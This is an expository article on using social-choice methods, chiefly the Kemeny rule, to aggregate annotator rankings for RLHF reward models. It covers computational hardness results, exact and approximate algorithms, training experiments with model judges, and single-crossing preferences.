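# Single-crossing preferences and Kemeny aggregation of annotator rankings for reward models

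## Annotator rankings, reward models and the Kemeny rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. The scores put the responses to a prompt in a single order, even when the annotators ordered them differently. Social choice theory, which grew out of the study of voting, examines how to combine many people's preferences into one collective choice. One of its best-known methods is the Kemeny rule, introduced by the mathematician John Kemeny in 1959, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the rankings people submitted. This ranking can be very slow to compute. Theorists have studied single-crossing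 preferences partly as a way around this problem. Preferences are single-crossing if the annotators can be lined up so that the order of each pair of responses switches at most once along the line.

### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common way of collecting preferences. An annotator reads two responses to a prompt and marks a point on a scale, for instance from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Most developers then keep only which response won. Some ask for longer rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The team trained on every pair in each ranking, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36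 for nine. It kept the pairs from one prompt together in a single batch because they are highly correlated, and shuffling them into the rest of the data made the reward model overfit.

The standard training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which treats each comparison as a noisy reading of a hidden score. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

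$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the labels that annotators actually gave as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

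A reward model that scores the chosen response one point higher gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and has a loss of 0.31. If it scores the rejected response one point higher, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. The difference is the log odds that one response beats the other, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this quantity as the reward when training a model to write summaries.

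In the last stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL term measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. A small gap in reward can therefore have large consequences. Suppose annotators split two to one between a pair of responses and the reward fits that pair exactly. The gap is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With $\beta=1$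 training doubles the odds of the favoured response against the other; with $\beta=10$ it multiplies them by 1,024. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that errors of aggregation which look minor in the reward model can grow in the finished language model.

### Pooling as a voting rule

Two-to-one splits among annotators are common. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled every item. Some of this disagreement arises because individual annotators are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The sample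 was small, at 75 comparisons in all, but it suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between annotators is noise.

It is hard to tell from the labels whether annotators differ in outlook or make random errors. On the 2,885 MultiPref items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, Jha found that the two groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Either explanation could account for this. If all four annotators shared the same view of every pair of responses and each erred independently a quarter of the time, the two groups would name opposite winners on about 18% of such items.

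The Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish annotators' mistakes from differences in what they want. If two annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$ and a third prefers $b$ to $a$, all three labels enter the same sum, and fitting finds the rewards that minimise the total. This is sensible if the third annotator made a mistake. But if the third annotator wants something else from the model, fitting resolves a disagreement, which Halpern and colleagues argue makes it a form of preference aggregation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", and that the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function. Under idealised conditions, the Bradley-Terry loss implicitly applies the Borda count, a points system for elections. Some developers instead take a majority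 vote on each pair before training, which is a different aggregation rule and discards the size of the majority.

A developer who pools labels has therefore adopted a voting rule, even if unintentionally. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) says that every designer of an RLHF pipeline must decide how to treat disagreement between annotators, and that technical reports often give only partial reasons, or none, for this and other design decisions. The Kemeny rule is one option for developers who want to make this choice openly.

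Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and a full ballot from every voter. Annotators see only a few of the possible responses, often different ones, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has ranked. A voting rule can settle the order of the responses that annotators ranked, but it does not determine how the reward model generalises to others.

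### The Kemeny and Slater rules

Suppose, then, that $n$ annotators each rank the same $m$ responses to one prompt, without ties. The list of their rankings is a *profile*. Write $n_{ab}$ for the number of annotators who rank $a$ above $b$. The *majority margin* of $a$ over $b$ is

$$M_{ab} = n_{ab} - n_{ba},$$

and the *majority relation* records, for each pair, which response has the positive margin. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, the *Kendall tau distance*:

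$$\mathrm{KT}(\succ,\succ') = \big|\{(a,b) : a \succ b \text{ and } b \succ' a\}\big|.$$

It runs from 0 for identical rankings to $m(m-1)/2$ for exact opposites. A *Kemeny ranking* is any ranking $\succ$ that minimises the total distance to the annotators' rankings $\succ_1,\dots,\succ_n$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KT}(\succ_i,\succ).$$

One argument for the rule is statistical. Suppose a correct ranking exists and each annotator independently orders each pair correctly with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. If a candidate ranking is the correct one, the probability of the observed profile is proportional to $p^{A}(1-p)^{D}$, where $A$ and $D$ are the total numbers of pairwise agreements and disagreements between the annotators and the candidate. Since $A+D$ is fixed, the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest $D$, which is the Kemeny ranking. The economist Peyton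 Young interpreted the rule this way and traced the idea to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Someone who rejects the idea of a correct ranking can still justify the rule as a compromise that overrides as few individual judgements as possible.

A related rule, Slater's, ignores how large the majorities are. A *Slater ranking* contradicts the majority on the fewest pairs, that is, it minimises

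$$\big|\{(a,b) : a \succ b \text{ and } M_{ba} > 0\}\big|.$$

The Kemeny total has a similar form, which Peters (2026) sets out in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. Take any pair. A ranking that places $a$ above $b$ disagrees on that pair with the $n_{ba}$ annotators who think otherwise. If the ranking sides with the majority, this is the smaller of the two counts. If it sides with the minority, it is the larger count, which equals the smaller one plus the margin. Adding up over all pairs gives

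$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KT}(\succ_i,\succ) \;=\; \sum_{\{a,b\}} \min(n_{ab},n_{ba}) \;+\; \sum_{\substack{a \succ b \\ M_{ba}>0}} M_{ba}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the profile, so it is the same for every ranking. A Kemeny ranking is therefore one that minimizes the second sum, which adds up the margins of the pairwise majorities that the ranking reverses.

This turns the problem into one about graphs. The *majority graph* has a point for each response and an arrow from $a$ to $b$ whenever a majority prefers $a$ to $b$, labelled with the margin. If the graph has no cycles, the responses can be ranked so that every arrow points down. This ranking contradicts no majority, and it is both the Kemeny and the Slater ranking, up to majority ties. If the graph has cycles, every ranking has some arrows pointing up, and reversing those arrows removes all the cycles. Conversely,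 any set of reversals that removes all the cycles yields a ranking that contradicts none of the other arrows. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore the same as finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin whose reversal makes the graph acyclic. This is the weighted *feedback arc set* problem. Slater's rule minimizes the number of reversed arrows instead. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) notes that the two rules coincide when all the margins are equal.

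*RRC* (2026) already uses the arrow form in training. It takes its comparisons from a generative reward model, a language model that acts as a judge and can give verdicts that are inconsistent with one another. The paper weights each verdict by its support, for example the number of votes it received, and proposes the Kemeny rule to combine the verdicts into one consistent ranking from which to compute rewards.

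*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the Kemeny rule to reward models by choosing the parameters whose ranking has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators. This replaces the smooth Bradley-Terry loss with one that is 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. When rewards must be a linear function of a response's features, this version can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. The ordinary Kemeny rule, which can choose any ranking, never does this.

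### A cycle with three annotators

Cycles can arise even when every annotator is perfectly consistent. The standard example, which appears in Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, needs only three people and three options. Let the first annotator rank the responses $abc$ (that is, $a$ best and $c$ worst), the second $bca$ and the third $cab$. The first and third prefer $a$ to $b$. The first and second prefer $b$ to $c$. The second and third prefer $c$ to $a$. Each majority is two to one, so

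$$M_{ab} = M_{bc} = M_{ca} = 1,$$

and the majority graph is a circle, $a \to b \to c \to a$. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Three responses have six possible rankings, few enough to check by hand:

| Ranking | Distance to $abc$ | Distance to $bca$ | Distance to $cab$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $abc$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $bca$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $cab$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $acb$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
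| $bac$ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| $cba$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The annotators' own three rankings tie for best, each with a total distance of 4. Counting arrows gives the same result. Each of the three pairs has one dissenter, so every ranking's total is 3 plus 1 for each arrow it contradicts. The ranking $abc$ contradicts only $c \to a$, so its total is $3+1=4$. The ranking $acb$ contradicts both $b \to c$ and $c \to a$, so its total is $3+2=5$. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) states generally that whenever every pair splits two to one, the total distance is the number of pairs plus the number of arrows contradicted.

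The Kemeny rule thus leaves a three-way tie, and breaking it means satisfying one annotator completely at the expense of the other two. On the same data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three responses get the same reward, because each wins three of its six comparisons. This is arguably the fairer outcome. Any single ranking has to break the cycle somewhere, but Halpern and colleagues also describe methods that avoid this by spreading probability over the responses in the cycle.

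With more annotators, the margins can determine where to break the cycle. Suppose that three annotators rank $abc$, two rank $bca$ and two rank $cab$. The majorities still form a cycle, but $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$ by a margin of 3, while $c$ beats $a$ by only 1. The Kemeny rule reverses the majority with the smallest margin, so $abc$ is now the only Kemeny ranking, with a total distance of 8 against 10 for $bca$ and $cab$. Slater's rule counts reversed majorities without weighting them by margin, so the three rankings still tie.

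### The difficulty of finding the best ranking

Checking every ranking works for three responses, but nine responses have 362,880 possible rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion. Faster methods exist, but Peters proved that computing a Kemeny ranking is *NP-hard* even with only three annotators. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, including many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube.

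NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, which may look nothing like the rankings that people produce. Elkind and colleagues describe a common response to hard problems, which is to look for "islands of tractability", restricted kinds of input that a polynomial-time algorithm can handle. In voting, the obvious candidates were patterns of preference that economists had already studied because they rule out Condorcet cycles, including single-crossing preferences. Elkind and colleagues also cite evidence that such cycles are rare in real elections. But voters often divide along a familiar political line, and it is far from obvious that people comparing a chatbot's answers do. The questions to settle are whether a restriction on how annotators disagree would make the Kemeny rule computable in polynomial time, and whether real annotators meet that restriction.

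## How many annotators and responses make exact aggregation slow

The time it takes to find a Kemeny ranking depends very differently on the number of annotators, $n$, and the number of responses, $m$. Complexity theorists have mostly fixed $n$ and asked whether the problem is NP-hard when $m$ can grow without limit. It is NP-hard for every $n \geq 3$. But developers usually collect only a handful of responses per prompt, so $m$ stays small however many annotators rank them.

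### The number of annotators

With one annotator, the Kemeny ranking is that annotator's own. Two annotators either agree on a pair of responses, which gives a margin of 2, or disagree, which gives a tie. Neither annotator's ranking contradicts a majority, so both are Kemeny rankings.

Peters recounts the history of results for more than two annotators. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for every even $n$ from 4 up. In 2019, Georg Bachmeier and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for seven annotators. Hardness for $n$ annotators implies hardness for $n+2$, because adding two annotators with exactly opposite rankings leaves every pairwise margin unchanged. The 2019 result therefore covered every odd number from seven up, and only three and five remained open.

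| Annotators | Finding a Kemeny ranking | Reason or first proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Easy | Any annotator's own ranking is optimal |
| 4, 6, 8, … | NP-hard | Dwork and colleagues, 2001 |
| 7, 9, 11, … | NP-hard | Bachmeier and colleagues, 2019 |
| 3 and 5 | NP-hard | Peters, July 2026 |

Hardness took longer to prove for odd numbers of annotators because an odd number cannot tie. Hardness proofs usually start from the feedback arc set problem on an arbitrary graph, where many pairs of points have no arrow between them. With an even number of annotators, a missing arrow is a tied pair. Four annotators are enough, because putting an extra point in the middle of every arrow doesn't change how many arrows need reversing, and four rankings can always produce the resulting graph. With an odd number, every pair has a winner, so the majority graph is a *tournament*, a graph with an arrow between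 every two points. A proof then has to choose directions for all the arrows missing from the original problem without changing the answer.

In 2006, Noga Alon proved that the feedback arc set problem is NP-hard on tournaments, a question that had been open since 1992, and Vincent Conitzer published a more explicit construction. This showed that the Kemeny problem is hard for odd numbers of annotators in general, but possibly only for large ones. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven annotators could produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments. Three annotators cannot produce some of those tournaments, so that last case needed a new construction.

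### The reduction from MAX CUT

MAX CUT is the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Peters converts any graph into three rankings. The smallest total distance from a single ranking to these three gives the size of the largest cut. A fast method for aggregating three annotators' rankings would therefore also solve MAX CUT quickly.

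The construction builds on a small example with exactly two best rankings. Suppose three annotators rank six responses $AEFBCD$, $BDFACE$ and $CDEABF$. They split two to one on every pair. The majority prefers the alphabetically earlier response, except that $D$ beats $A$, $E$ beats $B$ and $F$ beats $C$. Every ranking contradicts at least three of the 15 majorities, and only $ABCDEF$ and $DAEBFC$ contradict exactly three. Both have a total distance of $15+3=18$.

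Peters gives each point of the graph its own copy of this example and reads $ABCDEF$ as "left" and $DAEBFC$ as "right". Each letter now stands for a block of $K$ responses instead of one. Contradicting one more arrow between two blocks would add $K^2$ to a ranking's total disagreement, more than it could remove anywhere else. An optimal ranking therefore puts every copy in one of its two best orders.

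Each edge of the graph adds two more responses, $\ell$ and $r$. Peters chooses their arrows so that the best position for $\ell$ adds $K$ less to the total if at least one end of the edge is on the left, and likewise for $r$ if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions apply to an edge that runs between the groups, and only one applies to any other edge, so each edge in the cut lowers the total by exactly $K$ more than an edge outside it. The order of the edge responses among themselves changes the total by less than $K$, which is too little to offset even one edge in the cut. The proof ends with three rankings that produce all the required arrows.

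An AI model found this reduction. Peters had been asking language models about the five-annotator case for some time, with little success. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved it after working alone for 6 hours and 45 minutes. The prompt included the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and a warning against trying to adapt Conitzer's construction to five annotators. That first proof needed 26 candidates in each copy of the basic example, compared with six in the final version. A later run of roughly four hours produced the result for three annotators. Peters then simplified the argument with help from GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and formalised its correctness in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* independently proves the same theorem, also starting from MAX CUT. It also shows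 that with three annotators there is probably no fast way even to check whether a proposed ranking is optimal.

Neither result implies that short lists are hard to aggregate. In Peters's construction, a graph with $v$ points needs blocks of $K=1000(v+1)^4$ responses. The smallest graph that meets its conditions and has an edge has seven points, which requires 172 million responses in total. The blocks are larger than the argument needs, but the theorem still describes how the work grows as the list gets longer.

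Exact aggregation is easy for any number of annotators if more than two thirds of them agree on every pair. If the majorities among $n$ annotators formed a cycle of $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, they would together contain more than $2n$ judgements. But each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so $n$ annotators can supply at most $2n$. Cycles of three are therefore impossible, which rules out longer cycles too. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* proves that this threshold is exact. With ten annotators, the problem is easy if at least seven are guaranteed to agree on every pair, but NP-hard if the guarantee is only six.

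The condition has to hold for every pair, so one close call among nine responses is enough to lose the guarantee. The 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers looks promising, but it doesn't rule out a close call. It would mean that about 84% of annotators were on the majority side if every pair were equally contested.

### The number of responses

The simplest exact method tries all $m!$ rankings. *Dynamic programming* does much better by reusing work. Take any set $S$ of responses and suppose they fill the top places of the ranking. The best order within $S$ does not depend on how the remaining responses are arranged below, so it needs computing only once. Write $f(S)$ for the number of disagreements with annotators in that best order, counting only pairs inside $S$. One response $a$ must come last within $S$, below all the others, which contradicts every annotator who ranked $a$ above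 any of them. Trying each choice of $a$ gives

$$f(S) = \min_{a \in S}\Big[ f(S \setminus \{a\}) + \sum_{b \in S \setminus \{a\}} n_{ab} \Big],$$

where $n_{ab}$ is again the number of annotators who rank $a$ above $b$, and $f$ is zero for a single response.

The earlier three-annotator cycle, with rankings $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, shows how this works. The best order of $a$ and $b$ alone puts $a$ first and has one dissenter, so $f(\{a,b\})=1$. Putting $c$ last adds two disagreements from the annotators who rank $c$ above $a$ and one from the annotator who ranks $c$ above $b$, for a total of 4. Putting $a$ or $b$ last also gives 4, which matches the three-way tie found by listing all six rankings.

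The method goes through $2^m$ sets of responses. For each set, it tries at most $m$ choices for the last response and adds up to $m$ numbers for each choice, so it takes about $2^m m^2$ steps. The times below assume a computer that does a billion steps a second.

| Responses | Possible rankings | Steps for dynamic programming | Time for dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 256 | Under a microsecond |
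| 9 | 362,880 | 41,472 | 0.04 milliseconds |
| 20 | $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{8}$ | 0.4 seconds |
| 64 | $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.4 million years |

At the same speed, just listing the rankings of 20 responses would take 77 years. Dynamic programming is practical up to about 30 responses, where it needs around 16 minutes and a table with a billion entries. Each additional response doubles the memory and slightly more than doubles the time.

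The number of annotators has little effect on running time because it affects only the initial count of pairwise preferences, which takes one step per annotator per pair. A thousand annotators ranking nine responses produce 36,000 pairwise judgements to count, but the work after that is the same as for three annotators.

If annotators may declare two responses equally good, aggregation requires a version of the Kemeny rule that allows ties. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) describes considerable recent progress on exact methods for this case.

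### Methods for longer lists

Exact aggregation can still be feasible for 64 responses, because the rankings that people and models produce are usually far from the worst case. Majority preferences often settle much of the order. If the responses can be split into ordered groups so that each response beats every response in later groups by majority, then all Kemeny rankings keep the groups in that order. Each group can therefore be solved separately and the results joined. The time depends on the largest group that cannot be split further. If 64 responses split into groups of at most 12, dynamic programming needs fewer than 600,000 steps per group.

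*Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) extends this idea to individual pairs. Suppose a majority prefers $x$ to $y$, but a ranking places $y$ higher, with some other responses in between. Moving $y$ down to just below $x$ would respect that majority but might contradict majorities that prefer $y$ to the responses in between. Moving $x$ up to just above $y$ has a similar drawback. If the margin of $x$ over $y$ is large enough, one of the two moves must improve the ranking whatever lies between, so every Kemeny ranking places $x$ above $y$. Each pair settled this way reduces which responses can lie between other pairs, so repeating the test may settle more. In an example with eight candidates and four voters, an earlier version of the test settled 13 of the 28 pairs and the new one settled another 11.

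An *integer program* can then decide the remaining pairs. It has a variable $x_{ab}$ for each pair, equal to 1 if $a$ goes above $b$ and 0 otherwise, with $x_{ba}=1-x_{ab}$. For any three responses it requires

$$x_{ab}+x_{bc}+x_{ca} \le 2,$$

which rules out cycles, and it minimises the number of disagreements with annotators. For 64 responses this means 2,016 pairs and 83,328 such constraints, a size that general-purpose solvers can often handle. By fixing pairs in advance, Phung and Hamel extend exact solution to problems with up to a thousand candidates. There is no guarantee that every problem of that size will be manageable.

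Other exact methods are fast when annotators nearly agree. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as $1.5079^k$, plus a small term for reading the input, where $k$ is the total distance from the best ranking to the annotators' rankings. Ignoring constant factors, this is faster than dynamic programming on 20 responses when $k$ is below about 48. Twenty responses form 190 pairs, and each pair the annotators disagree on adds at least one to $k$, so the annotators would have to be unanimous on roughly three quarters of the pairs to keep $k$ that low.

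Developers who can accept an approximate ranking have faster options. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list the known guarantees. Copeland's method ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, and its ranking's total distance from the annotators' rankings is at most four times the optimum. Minimising differences in position instead of pairwise disagreements (Spearman's footrule) guarantees a factor of two. *What are the best systems?* (2022), which ranks language-processing systems across many tasks, uses the Borda count as a substitute for the Kemeny rule and cites a factor of five. In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy presented an *approximation scheme* that can get within any chosen margin of the optimum, such as 1%, in polynomial time. Its running time rises so steeply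 as the margin shrinks that it is mainly of theoretical interest.

These factors guarantee little when annotators are closely divided. In the earlier example with seven annotators, three ranked $abc$, two $bca$ and two $cab$. Each response beats one other, so Copeland's method has a three-way tie and may return any order, including $cba$. That is the worst of the six rankings, but its total distance is 13, less than twice the best ranking's 8. If every pair splits two to one, every ranking has at most twice the smallest total distance.

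Measured performance is more informative, and simple heuristics often do well. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) compared three methods on university rankings. A heuristic came very close to the exact totals from dynamic programming, while the Borda count did worst. Phung and Hamel (2026) also try a greedy version of their pair test, which accepts some pairs without proving them correct. They use the accepted pairs to divide the candidates into small groups, then solve each group exactly. The resulting rankings were optimal in a significant portion of their tests, which included 100 random profiles with 50 candidates each.

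### How long the lists are in practice

Lists in preference datasets are much shorter than this. InstructGPT's lists of four to nine responses, from 2022, are still long by current standards, since many newer datasets contain only pairs. HelpSteer3 (2025), which *RRC* uses for training, has 40,500 examples, each recording which of two responses is better. MultiPref has four annotators per item, but they also compare only two responses. The largest collection has 40 million pairs, curated by people and AI together. Skywork-Reward-V2, the open reward model that *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses, was trained on it.

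With two responses, the Kemeny ranking is the majority's choice. Cycles need at least three responses, so the computation is trivial for most of these datasets. It is also quick for InstructGPT's longest lists. Solving 100,000 prompts with nine responses each would take about four billion steps, or a few seconds at the speed assumed above, though a slow implementation might take minutes.

A developer with ordinary preference data therefore doesn't need single-crossing preferences to make the Kemeny rule fast. Such preferences could still be useful because they rule out majority cycles, which force even the best ranking to overrule a majority.

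### Where the number of responses becomes a problem

Reinforcement learning can produce longer lists than annotation does, because it compares several responses that the language model generates for each prompt. The lists are usually still manageable. *RRC* uses eight responses per prompt in its main experiments and 16 in some others, and one experiment by Liu and colleagues also uses 16. Dynamic programming on 16 responses takes 17 million steps, or about a fiftieth of a second. With 64 responses it is impossible, so a developer would need the methods for longer lists and would have to run them again for every prompt. Comparing every pair of the 64 would also require 2,016 judgements per prompt.

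Leaderboards are a second case, in which the candidates are whole AI systems and each test or task acts as a voter. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. Six language models ranked one another's answers to each question, and the Kemeny rule combined the rankings by choosing among only 720 possible orders. On the general test set, the average per-question correlation with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, was 0.37 for the Kemeny rule, 0.34 for Copeland's method and 0.30 for the Borda count. The best single model reached 0.31. With another measure of correlation, a different voting rule came out slightly ahead of Kemeny, and the results varied far more between questions than between rules. For lists this short, computing time is no reason to prefer a simpler rule, but the choice of rule may not make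 much difference either.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, mention a benchmark with 27 models and eight tasks, which dynamic programming would need about a minute and a half to rank. But they want an updated ranking after each new test result, and a minute and a half per update is slow. They therefore compare mostly fast methods, including the Elo ratings used in chess and Soft Condorcet Optimization, which replaces the count of pairwise disagreements with a smooth function that standard training methods can minimise. The two performed about equally well on synthetic data, but Soft Condorcet Optimization did clearly better on results from Atari games. Dynamic programming could not feasibly rank a leaderboard of 100 models even once, though integer programming perhaps could.

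The best ranking for each prompt can be found independently, even though a reward model puts all its scores on one scale. Ranking the responses to every prompt together would produce the longest list, with up to 81,000 candidates and more than three billion pairs in HelpSteer3. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the majority graph has no arrows between prompts, and the total distance is the sum of the distances for each prompt. The problem becomes hard only if something links the prompts, for instance if annotators compare answers to different questions or the developer requires the rewards to follow a simple formula, as with linear reward models.

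For long lists with large cycles, restrictions on the annotators' rankings could save real time, although some natural restrictions leave the problem NP-hard.

### Kemeny-style aggregation during training

*RRC* puts a version of the Kemeny rule into the training loop, with a generative reward model as the judge. Developers often turn the judge's verdicts into rewards by using the probability it assigns to its answer. This works poorly if the judge reasons before answering, because by the end it is nearly certain of whichever answer it gives. RRC instead uses the verdicts to rank the responses and bases the reward on the ranking.

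For each prompt, the language model generates eight responses, and the judge compares all 28 pairs. In the version with voting, it compares each pair eight times, which makes 224 verdicts. A greedy procedure then builds the ranking:

1. Take the undecided pair with the largest difference in votes and place the winner above the loser.
2. Add everything that follows from the decisions so far. If $a$ is above $b$ and $b$ is above $c$, then $a$ is above $c$.
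3. Repeat until every pair has an order, discarding any verdict that would create a cycle.

The reward for a response is 0.1 times the number of responses ranked below it. The procedure is essentially the ranked pairs election method. It tends to overrule weak majorities, as the Kemeny rule does, but it doesn't always find the ranking with the smallest total distance.

The paper also tests a less compute-intensive variant that skips the greedy procedure. It compares each new response with eight fixed "anchor" responses, which a reference model wrote in advance, and counts the wins. The results below are for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge of the same size. AlpacaEval2 is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which an AI judge compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model.

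| Source of the reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the judge's answer | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the other seven responses | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| The same, with eight votes per pair and the greedy procedure | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against eight anchor responses | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

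Most of the improvement comes from replacing probabilities with counts of wins, and the best result comes from a variant with no Kemeny step. Removing the greedy procedure lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 1.9 points with the larger judge and by 0.6 with a smaller one. The paper's headline gain, from 35.8% to 41.3%, therefore reflects the method as a whole and is not evidence for the Kemeny rule in particular.

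Liu and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit. They first measured how often AI judges contradict themselves and found cycles in 5% to 9% of sets of four responses, depending on the judge. Their method finds an approximate Kemeny ranking, deletes the verdicts that contradict it and computes rewards from the rest. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it scored 52.9%, against 51.6% for plain win rates with the cycles left in and 52.5% for HodgeRank, an older method based on least squares. Each figure averages five training runs, and single runs typically differed from the average by about a point, so the 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is well within the noise.

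In both studies the votes come from a model judge. When one judge ranks $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$, at least one of its verdicts is probably a mistake, and deleting the weakest is a reasonable repair. The combined preferences of several human annotators can form a cycle even when nobody has made a mistake, and breaking it then overrules someone's considered preference. Gains from repairing a model judge's verdicts are therefore weak evidence about what the Kemeny rule would do for human annotators.

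These experiments don't need a greedy shortcut either. Liu and colleagues report that their shortcut takes less than a millisecond for groups of up to eight responses, while the judge takes one to ten seconds to compare all the pairs. Exact dynamic programming on eight responses needs 16,384 steps, which a compiled program could also finish in well under a millisecond.

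## Testing whether a set of rankings is single-crossing

Before relying on single-crossing preferences to rule out majority cycles, a developer must check that the annotators' rankings are single-crossing. The check is fast if every annotator has ranked every response. But most preference data consists of scattered comparisons, which can make the check very hard or may not contain enough information to settle it.

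### Definition and origin

Suppose the annotators are numbered from 1 to $n$. Their profile of rankings is single-crossing in that order if, for every pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the annotators who rank $a$ above $b$ all come before, or all come after, those who rank $b$ above $a$. Either group may be empty. A profile is *single-crossing* if some order of the annotators has this property. In that order, the ranking of each pair switches at most once, though different pairs may switch in different places. Elkind and colleagues suggest picturing this by writing the rankings as columns side by side, in that order, and drawing a line through each response's successive positions. Any two of these lines cross at most once.

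The idea comes from the economics of taxation. Dey (2018), in *Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees*, traces it to the economist James Mirrlees, who published a paper on optimal income tax in 1971. Kevin Roberts in 1977 and Paul Rothstein in 1990 developed it for voting. In a simple version, everyone pays the same tax rate $t$ and the government shares out the revenue as an equal grant $g(t)$. Someone with a fixed income $y$ ends up with $(1-t)y + g(t)$, and so prefers a high rate $t_H$ to a low rate $t_L$ exactly when

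$$y < \frac{g(t_H)-g(t_L)}{t_H-t_L}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every voter. If one voter prefers the higher rate, every poorer voter does too, so when voters are ordered by income, the preference between any two tax rates switches at most once.

### Single-peaked preferences

*Single-peaked* preferences, a better-known restriction introduced by the economist Duncan Black in 1948, order the responses along a line rather than ordering the annotators. Each annotator has a favourite response on the line and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Annotators might have such preferences if the responses differ only in length and each annotator has an ideal length. Of any three responses, the one between the other two on the line is never an annotator's least favourite.

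Neither single-crossing nor single-peakedness implies the other. For example, the rankings $abc$, $cab$ and $cba$ from three annotators are single-crossing but not single-peaked. In this order, the pairs $a,c$ and $b,c$ each switch once, between the first and second annotators, and $a,b$ switches once, between the second and third. In a single-peaked profile, no annotator ranks the middle of three responses last, but here each response comes last in one ranking.

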